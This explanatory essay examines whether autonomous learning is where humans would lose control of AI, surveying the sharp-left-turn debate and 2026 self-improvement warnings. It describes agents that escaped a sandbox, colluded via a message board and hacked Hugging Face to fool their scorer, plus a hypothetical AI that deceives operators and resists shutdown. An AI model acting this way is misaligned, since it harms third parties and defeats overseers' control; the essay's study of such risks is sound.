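# Autonomous learning in AI systems and the loss of human control

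## What it means for an AI system to learn on its own

In autonomous learning, an AI system chooses the experiences it learns from, judges what to keep, and behaves differently from then on. People and animals learn this way all their lives, but the language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants mostly do not. A company trains a model and releases it, and the model then stays the same until the company releases a new one.

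Many researchers want AI systems to keep learning after release, because an assistant that improved by doing its job would be far more valuable than one that retained nothing from its earlier work. Some AI safety researchers think this is also the step at which humanity could lose control of advanced AI. Others think humans could lose control even of models that never learn after release. Much of the disagreement depends on what people still do by hand when they make a model.

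### How companies make and release a model

A language model is a neural network whose weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are set by training rather than written by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, developers and data workers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, clean them, and remove duplicates and some of the harmful material. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

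The result is a base model, which has broad information but has not been trained to respond in a particular way. Post-training shapes how it responds. Developers may train the model further on examples of good answers, or they may use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The process needs a learning signal, which indicates which outputs were better. This signal can come from people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from a verifier, an automatic check such as a software test that decides whether an output is correct. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, then release it, usually inside a larger system with a chat window, filters, web access and software that lets the model use tools. The released model is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while it is in use. Its release begins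 deployment, the period in which a model does real work. A model used only inside the company is also deployed.

Suppose a programmer uses such a system as her coding assistant. Her company records every appointment in UTC, the world's reference time, but on Monday the assistant writes code that records local time. She tells it about the rule, and it corrects the code and uses UTC for the rest of the afternoon. On Tuesday she opens a new session and asks for similar code, and the assistant again writes code that records local time.

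When a user corrects a language model's mistake, the model can use the correction for the rest of that conversation, but its weights don't change, so it may repeat the mistake in the next one. The company may keep the conversation, and staff may select it from millions to help train the next model, which may be released months later without the fault. Developers also fine-tune released models between major versions and connect them to databases of recent facts, which spares them a new round of pretraining. At each of these points, a person, or a procedure that a person designed, decides what the model will learn from.

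Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, compare the training of current AI systems to an assembly line, on which engineers and data scientists curate the data and devise a reward for each part of the training. A deployed model, they write, learns "essentially nothing", because the field has outsourced learning to human experts. They contrast this with a toddler with a new toy, who may try things at random, copy another child or follow a parent's instructions, and switches between these without help. The architecture they propose includes a controller for that switching. They also see a practical problem, because real life keeps changing and producing cases unlike anything in the training data, and a bigger training set cannot permanently solve that.

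"Essentially nothing" is fair for the weights but too strong for the product the programmer uses, because a good deal around the model can change while its weights stay fixed.

### Where a correction can stay

Monday's correction could stay in the context window, the text a model can read at one time while producing an answer. If the programmer had left the session open, the rule would still have been there on Tuesday. The assistant could also write the rule to an external memory, a file or database outside the weights, which the surrounding software could load into the context window at the start of every session. Chatbots and coding tools already do this. The correction could also be built into the program and tools around the model. For example, a test that rejects local times would catch the mistake on Tuesday even if the model made it again. Or the company could train the model on the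 correction, changing the weights so that the model is more likely to use UTC. Companies seldom do that automatically to a model in use, partly because of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material.

Continual learning is lasting change of this kind during deployment, wherever the system stores it. Whether a system learns continually is nearly a yes-or-no question, but how well it does so varies with how often it updates, how much useful knowledge or skill it gains from each experience, and how much of its old ability it keeps. An assistant with a notes file is therefore a continual learner. It is a weak one, because a person had to notice the mistake and a note about clocks will not help with the next unwritten rule of the company's code.

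Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems into four levels by what it is that adapts:

- Frozen: every query stands alone, and nothing carries over even from one turn of a conversation to the next.
- In-context (CL1): information builds up over the turns of one session and vanishes when the session ends. This is the assistant on Monday afternoon.
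- Storage-based (CL2): the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later turns or sessions, while the weights stay fixed.
- Parameter-based (CL3): experience in deployment changes the system's own parameters, such as its weights, and the change lasts across sessions.

On this scale, "frozen" has a narrower meaning than usual. An ordinary chatbot has frozen weights but still ranks one level above a frozen system, because its tenth reply depends on the previous nine.

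After turn $t$ of session $s$, an AI system has an internal state $z_{s,t}$, which contains everything it retains from past experience (earlier text, notes and weights). Its reply to an input $x$ is a random draw from a distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a fully frozen system, $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ for every turn and session, so the same input always gives the same distribution of replies, no matter who sends it or when. At the other levels, the state changes. Two copies of a product that serve different users then become different systems, and a test on release day describes only their shared initial state.

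Real products mix the levels, and the levels themselves overlap. Pacchiardi and colleagues count files of reusable "skills" as storage but put changes to an agent's own architecture on the top level with weight changes, so the program around the model belongs partly to each. They exclude new versions from the provider and one-off fine-tuning by a user because neither adapts continuously and autonomously. That exclusion is reasonable, but it adds the question of who chooses the changes, which should be treated separately, to a scale that otherwise seems to be about storage.

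### Three questions in place of one

Someone who complains that AI models "can't learn" may have any of these in mind:

- Does the system change during use?
- Who selects the data and the learning signal?
- Can the gains build on one another without limit?

Learning is open-ended if the answer to the last of these questions is yes. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, finds generation, selection and open-ended accumulation in both evolution and science. Something produces variants, something keeps the better ones, and the next variants start from what survived. He writes that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out with more and better mathematics than they took in, without any new training data.

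Byrnes thought that the public models of January 2025 did not have the whole set to any significant degree. They could generate ideas and often spot bad ones, but these corrections did not accumulate. A person who sees that a belief makes no sense drops it for good, and a healthy science removes discredited ideas from its textbooks. But a model that catches its own error keeps the benefit only as long as the context window lasts, as the programmer saw on Tuesday.

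Five cases show how far the answers can come apart.

| Case | Does it change during use? | Who selects the data and the learning signal? | Can gains build without limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with saved notes | Yes, in external memory | User and system together | Doubtful, since fixed weights must do all the work with the notes |
| Model that staff retrain every week | Only from one version to the next | Staff | Only as far as staff carry them |
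| AlphaZero | No, it learned in training | It made its own games; people supplied the rules | Within the game |
| Human scientist | Yes | The scientist, with colleagues and experiments as a check | No known limit |
| AI that does AI research | Not necessarily, though its successor differs | People and AI, with the AI's share growing | Open |

Weekly retraining changes the weights, the most fundamental place where a system stores what it learns, but it is not autonomous learning as long as staff choose the material. A notes file changes the system much less but comes closer to autonomous learning, because the system often decides for itself what to write down. Weekly retraining can also become more autonomous. If staff stop reading the conversations used for training and let a program score and select them, a machine is now choosing the material, even though the schedule looks the same from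 outside. Autonomy here depends on how many of the decisions people still make, so it can increase without anyone announcing a new kind of system.

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is the usual example of a machine that taught itself. It played against itself, and its weights improved the longer it trained. All of this happened before anyone used it, so strictly speaking it never learned in deployment. It also had an advantage few learners have, because people had built in a simulator that could detect checkmate, which gave it an effectively endless supply of perfect verdicts. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, provide the same kind of feedback in mathematics. Byrnes points out that human mathematicians built their subject without such programs. They relied on discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together, which improved with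 practice even without outside confirmation. Law, military strategy and running a business have no comparable automatic check either, so a system that learned on its own in those fields would need another source for its learning signal.

### Learning and recursive self-improvement

The idea that AI could do AI research dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In this process, now called recursive self-improvement, AI helps with the research that produces better AI, which then helps more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes three routes, through better code and designs, better data, and many AI systems that divide the labour and specialise. None requires a program that rewrites itself. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026),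 the process can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" even more broadly, to include cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

Autonomous learning is different from recursive self-improvement, and either can occur without the other. A research model with frozen weights could design its successor and then be retired without retaining anything from the work. That would be a round of recursive self-improvement in which no system learned on the job. Humans, by contrast, have learned without being redesigned. People today have much the same brains as the people of ancient Egypt but know vastly more. The two processes could also reinforce each other. AI research produces better methods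 for learning during use, and an AI researcher that drew lasting lessons from its own experiments would be better at research.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, set a stricter test than most. They write one round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)}),$$

where $X$ is whatever the round changes, $\Phi$ is the feedback, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates and applies changes. A system can get better round after round while $\mathcal{I}$ stays the same, and Liu and colleagues would not call that recursive. For them the improver must itself change, and the changed version must go on to produce the later rounds. Whether it then produces larger gains is a separate matter, which takes a controlled comparison to settle.

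One survey covers two early tests of whether a revised improver outperforms an unrevised one. In the MetaRSI-v1 experiment, both improvers started from the same system with matched budgets. Over five rounds, the revised one gained 26.2 points and the unrevised one 20.7, and the gains per round shrank for both. In the AIDE² experiment, three 50-step runs on each side finished at about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which was better. So a better improver can produce larger gains, at least in one setting, but so far those gains have not accelerated. Economic theory allows for this outcome. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a loop in which AI and human labour produce better algorithms, which combine with computing power to produce better AI. This loop need not lead to explosive growth if ideas become harder to find or if one of its steps becomes a bottleneck.

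The companies still expect it to speed up. In June 2026, Anthropic published data on how far its models had accelerated coding, debugging and research, as Axios reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such a model would presumably also select its successor's training data, so people could stop choosing that data even if no model changed after its release.

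### What counts as losing control

In aviation, "loss of control" can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, and in the car industry that a vehicle leaves the path the driver intended. Writers on AI usually mean something more serious, though they disagree on how serious. The Safety Report's experts reserve the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies it whenever developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

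In the stricter sense of losing control, which the major warnings depend on, people can no longer correct the system, restrain it or shut it down. The looser sense covers much less serious cases. If a coding assistant updated its weights every night from thousands of programmers' sessions, and by Friday nobody at the company could say how it would behave, the company would have lost control only in the looser sense, because staff could quickly restore Monday's weights. Until they did, they would have drift, a growing difference between the system in use and the version they tested. Drift is fairly easy to produce and measure, but nobody can run an experiment on an irreversible loss of control, so evidence of drift should not be treated as evidence of irreversible loss.

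Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed published definitions of loss of control and found no consensus, particularly on whether the loss must be permanent. They propose three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does some harm and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps with great effort or expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in their example of human extinction.

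Loss of control also takes two forms, passive and active. In the passive form, people gradually hand over important decisions, because they trust the systems or because competitors are doing the same, until they can no longer take those decisions back. In the active form, the systems evade or resist human oversight. The Safety Report's experts list three conditions for the active form: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Developers now test for the capabilities and the propensity mostly before release, on weights that will not change afterwards, but a system that learned on its own could acquire either one later.

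## The case that autonomous learning is where control would be lost

Some argue that people would lose control of an AI system once it began to learn without people choosing what it learns from. It would discover things its developers did not know, and so gain options that they never trained it for or tested it on. Its skills would probably still work when it used those options, because mistaken beliefs make plans fail in any setting. But it might stop behaving well, because a system can succeed at everything it attempts while pursuing something its developers never wanted. By the time anyone noticed, it might be capable enough to prevent them from correcting it. Critics have disputed nearly every step of this argument.

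### Three ingredients and a "sharp left turn"

The argument starts from three ingredients that Steven Byrnes finds in both evolution and science: generation, selection and open-ended accumulation. Byrnes thinks a model that only generates and passes on ideas already matters a lot. It can keep up with human knowledge and add a little to it, as long as a person does the selecting and accumulating. Without that person, he expects it to produce nonsense, like the misleading AI-generated images that flooded search results. A system with all three ingredients would not need a person and could go arbitrarily far beyond what people know. In his view, general intelligence is the ability to figure out how to do an unfamiliar task, not knowledge of how to do many tasks.

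Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" to mean the change from AI systems that cannot learn in this open-ended way to systems that can. He distinguishes this from recursive self-improvement, which he compares to early humans breeding cleverer descendants. Despite the word "sharp", he would bet on the transition taking longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, though he expects people to waste that time.

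The phrase comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, who used it more loosely. His 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem* predicted that some team would one day build an AI whose abilities generalized so far beyond its training that it mastered physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment would fail at the same time. He wrote that this could happen through recursive self-improvement, but that humans had surpassed the other animals without it. Soares left the cause of the leap in ability open. Byrnes proposes one, which makes his version easier to work with because people can at least ask whether a given system has the three ingredients.

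### Situations of the system's own making

In machine learning, a distribution shift occurs when a system meets inputs unlike those it trained on. The change usually comes from outside, as when the climate cools and an animal's habits no longer help it survive. An open-ended learner also causes such shifts itself. For example, people invented ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception, none of which existed 100,000 years ago, and then had to decide what to do with them.

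The programmer's coding assistant could get into the same position. Suppose it now learns from its own work, with nobody selecting the lessons, and after some months understands the company's systems better than any employee. It has learned that the automatic tests that score its code run on a server whose settings it can edit. It could not have found this out before its release, so its developers never saw what it would do with the knowledge. They may have thought of tampering in general and trained against it, but the assistant will keep finding out things it didn't know when they trained it.

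More thorough testing would help, and Byrnes favours it, but he doubts it can ever give high confidence. An AI that could run a company would have to keep figuring out new things in areas that nobody can list in advance. He compares testing such an AI to predicting how a person's goals will change over decades, which is much harder than predicting how they will change while the person answers one question. He has watched people all his life and can look into at least one human mind, his own, yet he is still "radically uncertain" about what future humanity will be like.

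### Why the world corrects beliefs but not goals

Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky think this matters because good behaviour carries over to new situations less reliably than skill does. Their slogan is that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

Yudkowsky gave the reason in *AGI Ruin* (2022), in a passage that Byrnes quotes. When a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and training reduces the errors by repairing the belief, or the faulty way of forming beliefs that produced it. A wrong goal need not produce any error. Let $U$ be the goal the developers intend and $V$ the goal the system has actually acquired, and let $a_U(x)$ and $a_V(x)$ be the best actions in situation $x$ for each of them. If

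$$a_U(x) = a_V(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the training set } D,$$

then a system that acts on $V$ scores exactly as well in training as one that acts on $U$, and does as well in any test that uses situations from $D$. The two may still differ everywhere else. An open-ended learner keeps meeting situations outside $D$. Each one can expose a false belief, because the prediction fails, but exposes a wrong goal only if somebody who knows $U$ is watching.

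Soares adds that very different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan well, so capable systems should end up with similar skills in both. Those skills can serve many different objectives, and he sees no similar pressure that would move an AI's objectives towards the ones people prefer.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay from Goodfire AI, gives the example of a model that has learned from faulty data that the answers to logarithm problems almost always start with the digit 2. The model later relies on this hunch while simulating a suspension bridge in a storm. When the simulation goes wrong, the model traces the error and learns to distrust the hunch, without any trainer having to notice the problem. Now suppose that data meant to teach the model to be nice also rewarded flattery, so that the model came to value seeming nice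 and making people dependent on it. The model may well notice this about itself, but these values don't cause a similar failure that would prompt it to correct them. It decides what to change based on the desires it has at the time, so it might drop the flattery, drop the niceness, or merge them into some new trait. The essay grants that a model could also want to have the values its trainers intended, but somebody must first have instilled that wish cleanly enough for it to outweigh the model's other desires.

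The essay also places the problem earlier than Soares does, in training itself. Training environments always contain bugs, bad labels and loopholes that the engineers don't know about. These flaws do fairly little harm to a model's skills. Engineers who meant to train a model on weather data but accidentally loaded the Spanish Wikipedia would still get a more knowledgeable model. The flaws do more harm to a model's values, because a truly honest system would not always tell its graders what they most wanted to hear, so it would score lower than one that did.

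Soares imagines how the failure would look from inside a company he calls OpenMind. Its staff train AI systems in many video games and find that the systems pursue whatever objective the operators describe in English. They train the systems to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for shutdown, and to leave the landscape of Minecraft largely intact. The systems answer moral questions as well as any others, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system suddenly becomes far more capable. It still avoids wishful thinking, as it was trained to, because clear thinking is useful for any purpose, but it no longer accepts shutdown, because it can now see that it would achieve none of its goals if switched off. It begins to deceive its operators where that helps, and at this point they have lost control of it in the strict sense.

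But this is a story, and Soares offers little that could test it. He says that good answers to moral questions would be weak evidence either way. He admits that people who doubt him now are likely to keep doubting until it is too late. He could imagine changing his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he named none and hoped to recognize them when he saw them. Nobody can therefore count the great progress since 2022 as evidence for or against his view.

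### The evolution analogy and its replacement

Soares and Yudkowsky cite human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favoured apes with high inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. The humans this process produced learned to build rockets, but they also invented condoms, because they did not end up wanting to spread their genes above all else.

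The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks this comparison is worthless. An animal learns all its life, then dies, and its learning dies with it, so that only its genes carry anything over. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. That gives

$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.2 \text{ billion}$$

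updates in the time evolution takes to make one. If culture passes on only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genes do. So humans took off when culture began to save learning that had until then gone to waste. AI developers have no such store of waste to tap, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model and do not spread it over a billion short-lived ones. To repeat the human leap, Pope argues, a developer would have to give an inner learning process about a billion times the power of the outer one, leave human values out of its objective, and let it run unsupervised. He compares people who draw lessons from evolution to car makers who study the crashes of a firm run by "insane space clowns", who fitted landmines as hubcaps.

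Pope also denies that humans are an example of a system that behaved well in training and badly in deployment. People learn throughout their lives, so a modern person and a person of 100,000 years ago are the products of separate training runs in different surroundings.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's conclusion is too sweeping. If understanding the mechanism of one past case made it useless as evidence wherever the mechanism differs, people would have to throw out most arguments from comparable cases. That is a fair objection to the general rule, but Pope's calculation does remove the best reason to expect a jump as large as the human one. It doesn't affect the argument from the difference between beliefs and goals, which doesn't rely on the comparison with apes.

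Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach us much about it, and uses a fable instead. 100,000 years ago, a demigod called Ev designs humans, whom she wants to pass on their genes. She gives them a powerful ability to learn within a lifetime and innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests them in Africa, adjusts the design until they do well, and leaves. A human lifetime corresponds to the training of an AI, the drives correspond to the rewards that programmers write, and Ev's absence corresponds to a period in which AI systems figure things out without detailed human understanding or approval.

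When Ev comes back in 2025, people still like sugar and sex, but they also take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger drive she gave them. Some care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. She gave them curiosity so that they would explore their surroundings, and they use it to explore video games indoors. Byrnes thinks their culture has drifted over time towards things that satisfy the drives she gave them more directly than anything in the test environment could. Ev never managed to make people want to spread their genes as such. If she had, they would offer their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. The gap between her goal and their desires hardly showed in Africa 100,000 years ago, but it widened as people gained the power to reshape the world.

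Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, two other writers on AI, think Ev should be fairly pleased, because humans are not extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may one day settle the universe. Byrnes replies that there is no answer to whether she would be pleased, because Ev is fictional. If medicine replaced DNA with a hardier molecule, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on what she meant by "genes", so he claims only that she would be surprised.

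This is much weaker than what Soares claimed. Developers could tolerate many surprises if they could still respond to them. Ev couldn't, because she had left for 100,000 years, and she also lacked tools that AI developers have, such as isolated test environments and methods for inspecting a network's internals. Byrnes accepts both points and considers supervision while the system runs the more important one.

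### Whether judging is easier than doing

The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes the contrast Soares and Yudkowsky draw between beliefs and goals. He thinks they have it backwards, and that the ability to judge outcomes generalizes further than the ability to bring them about. One of his reasons comes from training practice. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a component that scores its outputs, and Millidge (2024) observes in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* that this component can be a small addition to a much larger network and still work well. A system that only judges outcomes can also assume the worst when it is unsure and usually do fine, while a system that has to steer an unpredictable world towards one particular result must handle its uncertainty precisely. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know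 very well what they want, even in situations new to them, long before they know how to get it.

Byrnes makes the same point with the example of a super-plague. He does not know how to make one, but he has an opinion about making one. People could therefore give an AI preferences about things that neither they nor it can do yet, and those preferences might still guide it when it is much more capable.

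This is a convincing reply to anyone who fears that a more capable AI will fail to understand what people value. But Soares is worried about what the AI will pursue, and an AI can know what people want without pursuing it. Millidge has a partial answer, because training uses the reward model's scores to shape what the larger model does. It is unclear whether this would keep working for a learner that keeps growing more capable. Millidge himself notes that a system optimising directly against a reward model may find bad outputs that score well, especially if the system is much more powerful than the reward model, which he says is typical today. An open-ended learner would become more powerful relative to any reward model that stayed the same. If the reward model learned too, something would have to keep its values in place, and Millidge says he does not fully understand how to instil values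 in a system that acts partly on trained habit and partly on planning.

Pope argues from the record of AI development. He lists eight alignment techniques, such as training on human ratings, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better optimisers and more efficient use of computing power. Across the 88 pairs, he expects no advance to make a technique unworkable, though some will cause problems that ordinary engineering should fix. He adds that anyone can check this by picking a pair at random and measuring how the advance affects the technique. This is a good proposal, but his examples are limited evidence about autonomous learning, because human researchers found all eleven advances and most of them make training cheaper or more accurate without changing what the model learns from. Pope himself calls choices of architecture "values neutral" in a way that choices of data are not.

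That remark brings Pope, the best-known critic of the sharp left turn, closer to Byrnes than the title of his essay suggests. Pope sees two ways in which AI progress could suddenly speed up. AI systems could contribute to AI research, or they could seek out and refine their own training data. He considers the second riskier, because "strange feedback loops" could lead a system away from values that people can live with.

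He still thinks the danger is manageable. Training a model to act a certain way mainly affects how it acts in similar circumstances. Models already learn from an enormous mixture of internet text without losing their alignment, so most additions to that mixture must be fairly harmless. And a system can only refine its data so far before it has to run new experiments, which take time and which people can see. He is less sure about the long-term effects of training models on the outputs of earlier models. Byrnes disputes the point about experiments, because some scientists learn far more from each measurement than others, and plenty of discoveries could be made by properly analysing papers that have already been published. If he is right, people could not judge how much an AI had learned by counting its experiments.

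### How closely people supervise the learner

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two camps by comparing what they assume about supervision, since each could be right about the case it has in mind. Millidge and Pope mostly picture an AI that learns with people close by, who can restate their preferences whenever something new comes up, while Soares and Yudkowsky picture one that repeats the loop of generating, selecting and accumulating many times with nobody watching.

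If an AI and a human researcher made each discovery together, the human could say what she thought of the new options before the AI acted on them. Byrnes is happy with this arrangement, which is how people used language models when he wrote, but he does not expect it to last. People stayed involved because the models could not select and accumulate well on their own. Once a model can, the human mainly slows it down. He also sees a problem for companies that hope to have AI solve alignment for them, because an AI that could replace human alignment researchers would need all three ingredients and would therefore already pose the problem it was supposed to solve.

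Or the AI's good motives might persist even when it works alone. An AI trying to design a protein would apply its inventiveness to the protein and leave its own motives unchanged. Byrnes doesn't know whether to believe this. Soares has argued that such inventiveness requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider its goals too. Byrnes finds this argument neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and says the answer depends on how the AI came to have the three ingredients. He also doubts that obedience would be enough, because governments allow and even fund research on dangerous viruses, and an AI that faithfully served their wishes would not stop that research.

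Developers might also build their intended goal directly into the AI's motivation, which Ev never managed to do. Byrnes grants that this is not certain to fail, but he leans towards pessimism, because if nobody can correct the system afterwards, the goal has to survive any number of new ideas and options, including the AI's ideas about itself. He also mentions what he calls a cop-out, which is to give AI systems social and moral drives like those of humans and accept whatever they come to want, as humanity already does with each new generation of children.

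The disagreement is easier to study if one asks how long a learner runs before anyone corrects it. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) calls this room for manoeuvre "slack". Natural selection left an enormous amount of it, with one noisy correction per lifetime. A model that gets human feedback on every output has very little, and a system that curates its own data and modifies its own learning process has a lot. The essay proposes training one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then comparing how well their good behaviour carries over to an unfamiliar situation. The result would bear directly on the claim that alignment fails to generalise, which neither side has tested on the kind of system they are arguing about. It would not settle the whole disagreement, however. A reader pointed out that Pope's side might concede if there turned out to be a lot of slack,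 but Soares's side would not concede if there were little, because they also doubt that humanity can and will make good use of that.

Byrnes sees the danger in the combination of open-ended learning and weak supervision. He expects the two to arrive together, but this is a forecast about how companies will behave, and it could be wrong even if he is right about beliefs and goals.

### What public warnings mean by the line

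Company heads, scientists and public bodies have also named a line that AI should not cross without safeguards, and for most of them that line is recursive self-improvement. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio comes closer than most to Byrnes's concern. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), he sees the danger in AI systems that pursue their own goals with no person checking their actions. One of his premises is that a computer that could learn as well as a human would generally overtake humans, because its copies could pool their experience. But his line concerns how freely a system acts, so a system that had stopped learning could still cross it.

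The 2026 statements are about AI building the next model. In June, Anthropic asked AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Over one weekend in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called for a slowdown as AI approached the point of improving itself without human oversight. Martin explains in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) that self-improving models would build their successors without relying on human adjustments.

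A group including the chief scientist of OpenAI, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, a co-founder of Anthropic and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made the same point in a white paper later that month. According to Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, they warn that AI able to automate its own development could fit a year of advances into weeks. They also call this far from certain, since a shortage of computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it.

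Governments have been vaguer. On 21 September 2026 the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), whose signatories include Mark Carney of Canada, Friedrich Merz of Germany and Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. They want AI to remain under human control, and suggest an international institution that could convene states when AI crosses "capability thresholds". They do not say which capabilities, and mention neither self-improvement nor learning in use. Three days later, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a group of civil society organisations asked governments to set a common, independently verified threshold for recursive self-improvement. The statement adds that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had already asked companies to limit recursive self-improvement. In November, the Future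 of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) described what it opposes as "AI that can build itself".

News reports sometimes conflate autonomous learning with recursive self-improvement. An Associated Press story, published in Fortune as *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), described models as "teaching themselves autonomously", which fits an assistant that learns on the job better than a laboratory where AI writes the training code for its successor. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) uses the term recursive self-improvement in its usual sense and adds that crossing this threshold is not dangerous by itself. He attributes the danger to rogue AI agents and a lack of human control.

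The difference would matter to anyone writing a rule. A limit on AI that builds its successors would cover a company whose AI systems that do research all had frozen weights, but not the learner Byrnes describes, which could become far more capable without any successor.

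## The case that control can be lost without it

The AI agents that defied their operators most seriously in 2026 had frozen weights. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their sealed environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Some people take this as proof that control can fail long before any system learns on its own. Others think it shows that loss of control is still far off, because a model can't outgrow the people who run it unless it can learn.

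### What a frozen model cannot do

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter take the second view in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They were responding to Sam Altman's claim on a podcast on 25 July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge defined the singularity in 1993 as the point at which machines exceed human intelligence and begin to improve themselves too fast for people to predict or control them.

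Riemer and Peter argue that today's models cannot do this because their weights are fixed by the time anyone uses them. The model that broke into Hugging Face was identical before and after the attack and "learned nothing from what it did". Producing a smarter model requires another training run on new data that people have curated. Models help improve parts of their own systems by generating training data or writing the software around them, but people start each of these loops.

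Riemer and Peter add that models have no goals of their own. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop to work through a long task, and the software has to give the model the goal again on every cycle. Nothing happens inside the model without the loop and the prompt. On this account, OpenAI's agents were only trying to pass the test they were given, and they found security holes while doing so. Riemer and Peter blame a "gross failure of security governance", and they dislike talk of agents "going rogue" because it excuses OpenAI's engineering.

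Even when an agent's weights don't change, a goal that software feeds back in on every cycle can direct the agent for days, as happened in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone on an exercise in attacking a piece of software. For the investigation, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written and done. Every agent had instructions to use one particular flaw, with a warning that any other approach would fail, but roughly 30 to 40% of the exercises had no solution of that kind.

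Agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents on a shared server and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the agents on the board cheat, and because they were inclined to help their "peers". Wijk and colleagues found that at least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

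OpenAI had asked these agents for a solution by one method, but they pursued a different goal, a passing score, by methods that the instructions excluded. Riemer and Peter could reply that the company had in effect made the score the goal, and then made it unreachable for a third of the agents. That is a fair criticism of the test, but agents that treat a written limit as an obstacle will cause trouble whenever a task is hard and the safeguards have a gap.

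The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour. One researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why they took orders from the board. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the material, running on one of the two models involved in the attack.

People and their software eventually stopped the attack. A large share of the agents halted at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, although the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems went on longer. Nobody lost control in the strict, permanent sense. But in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it may be the last one people get.

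### Whether the fault lay with the models or their keepers

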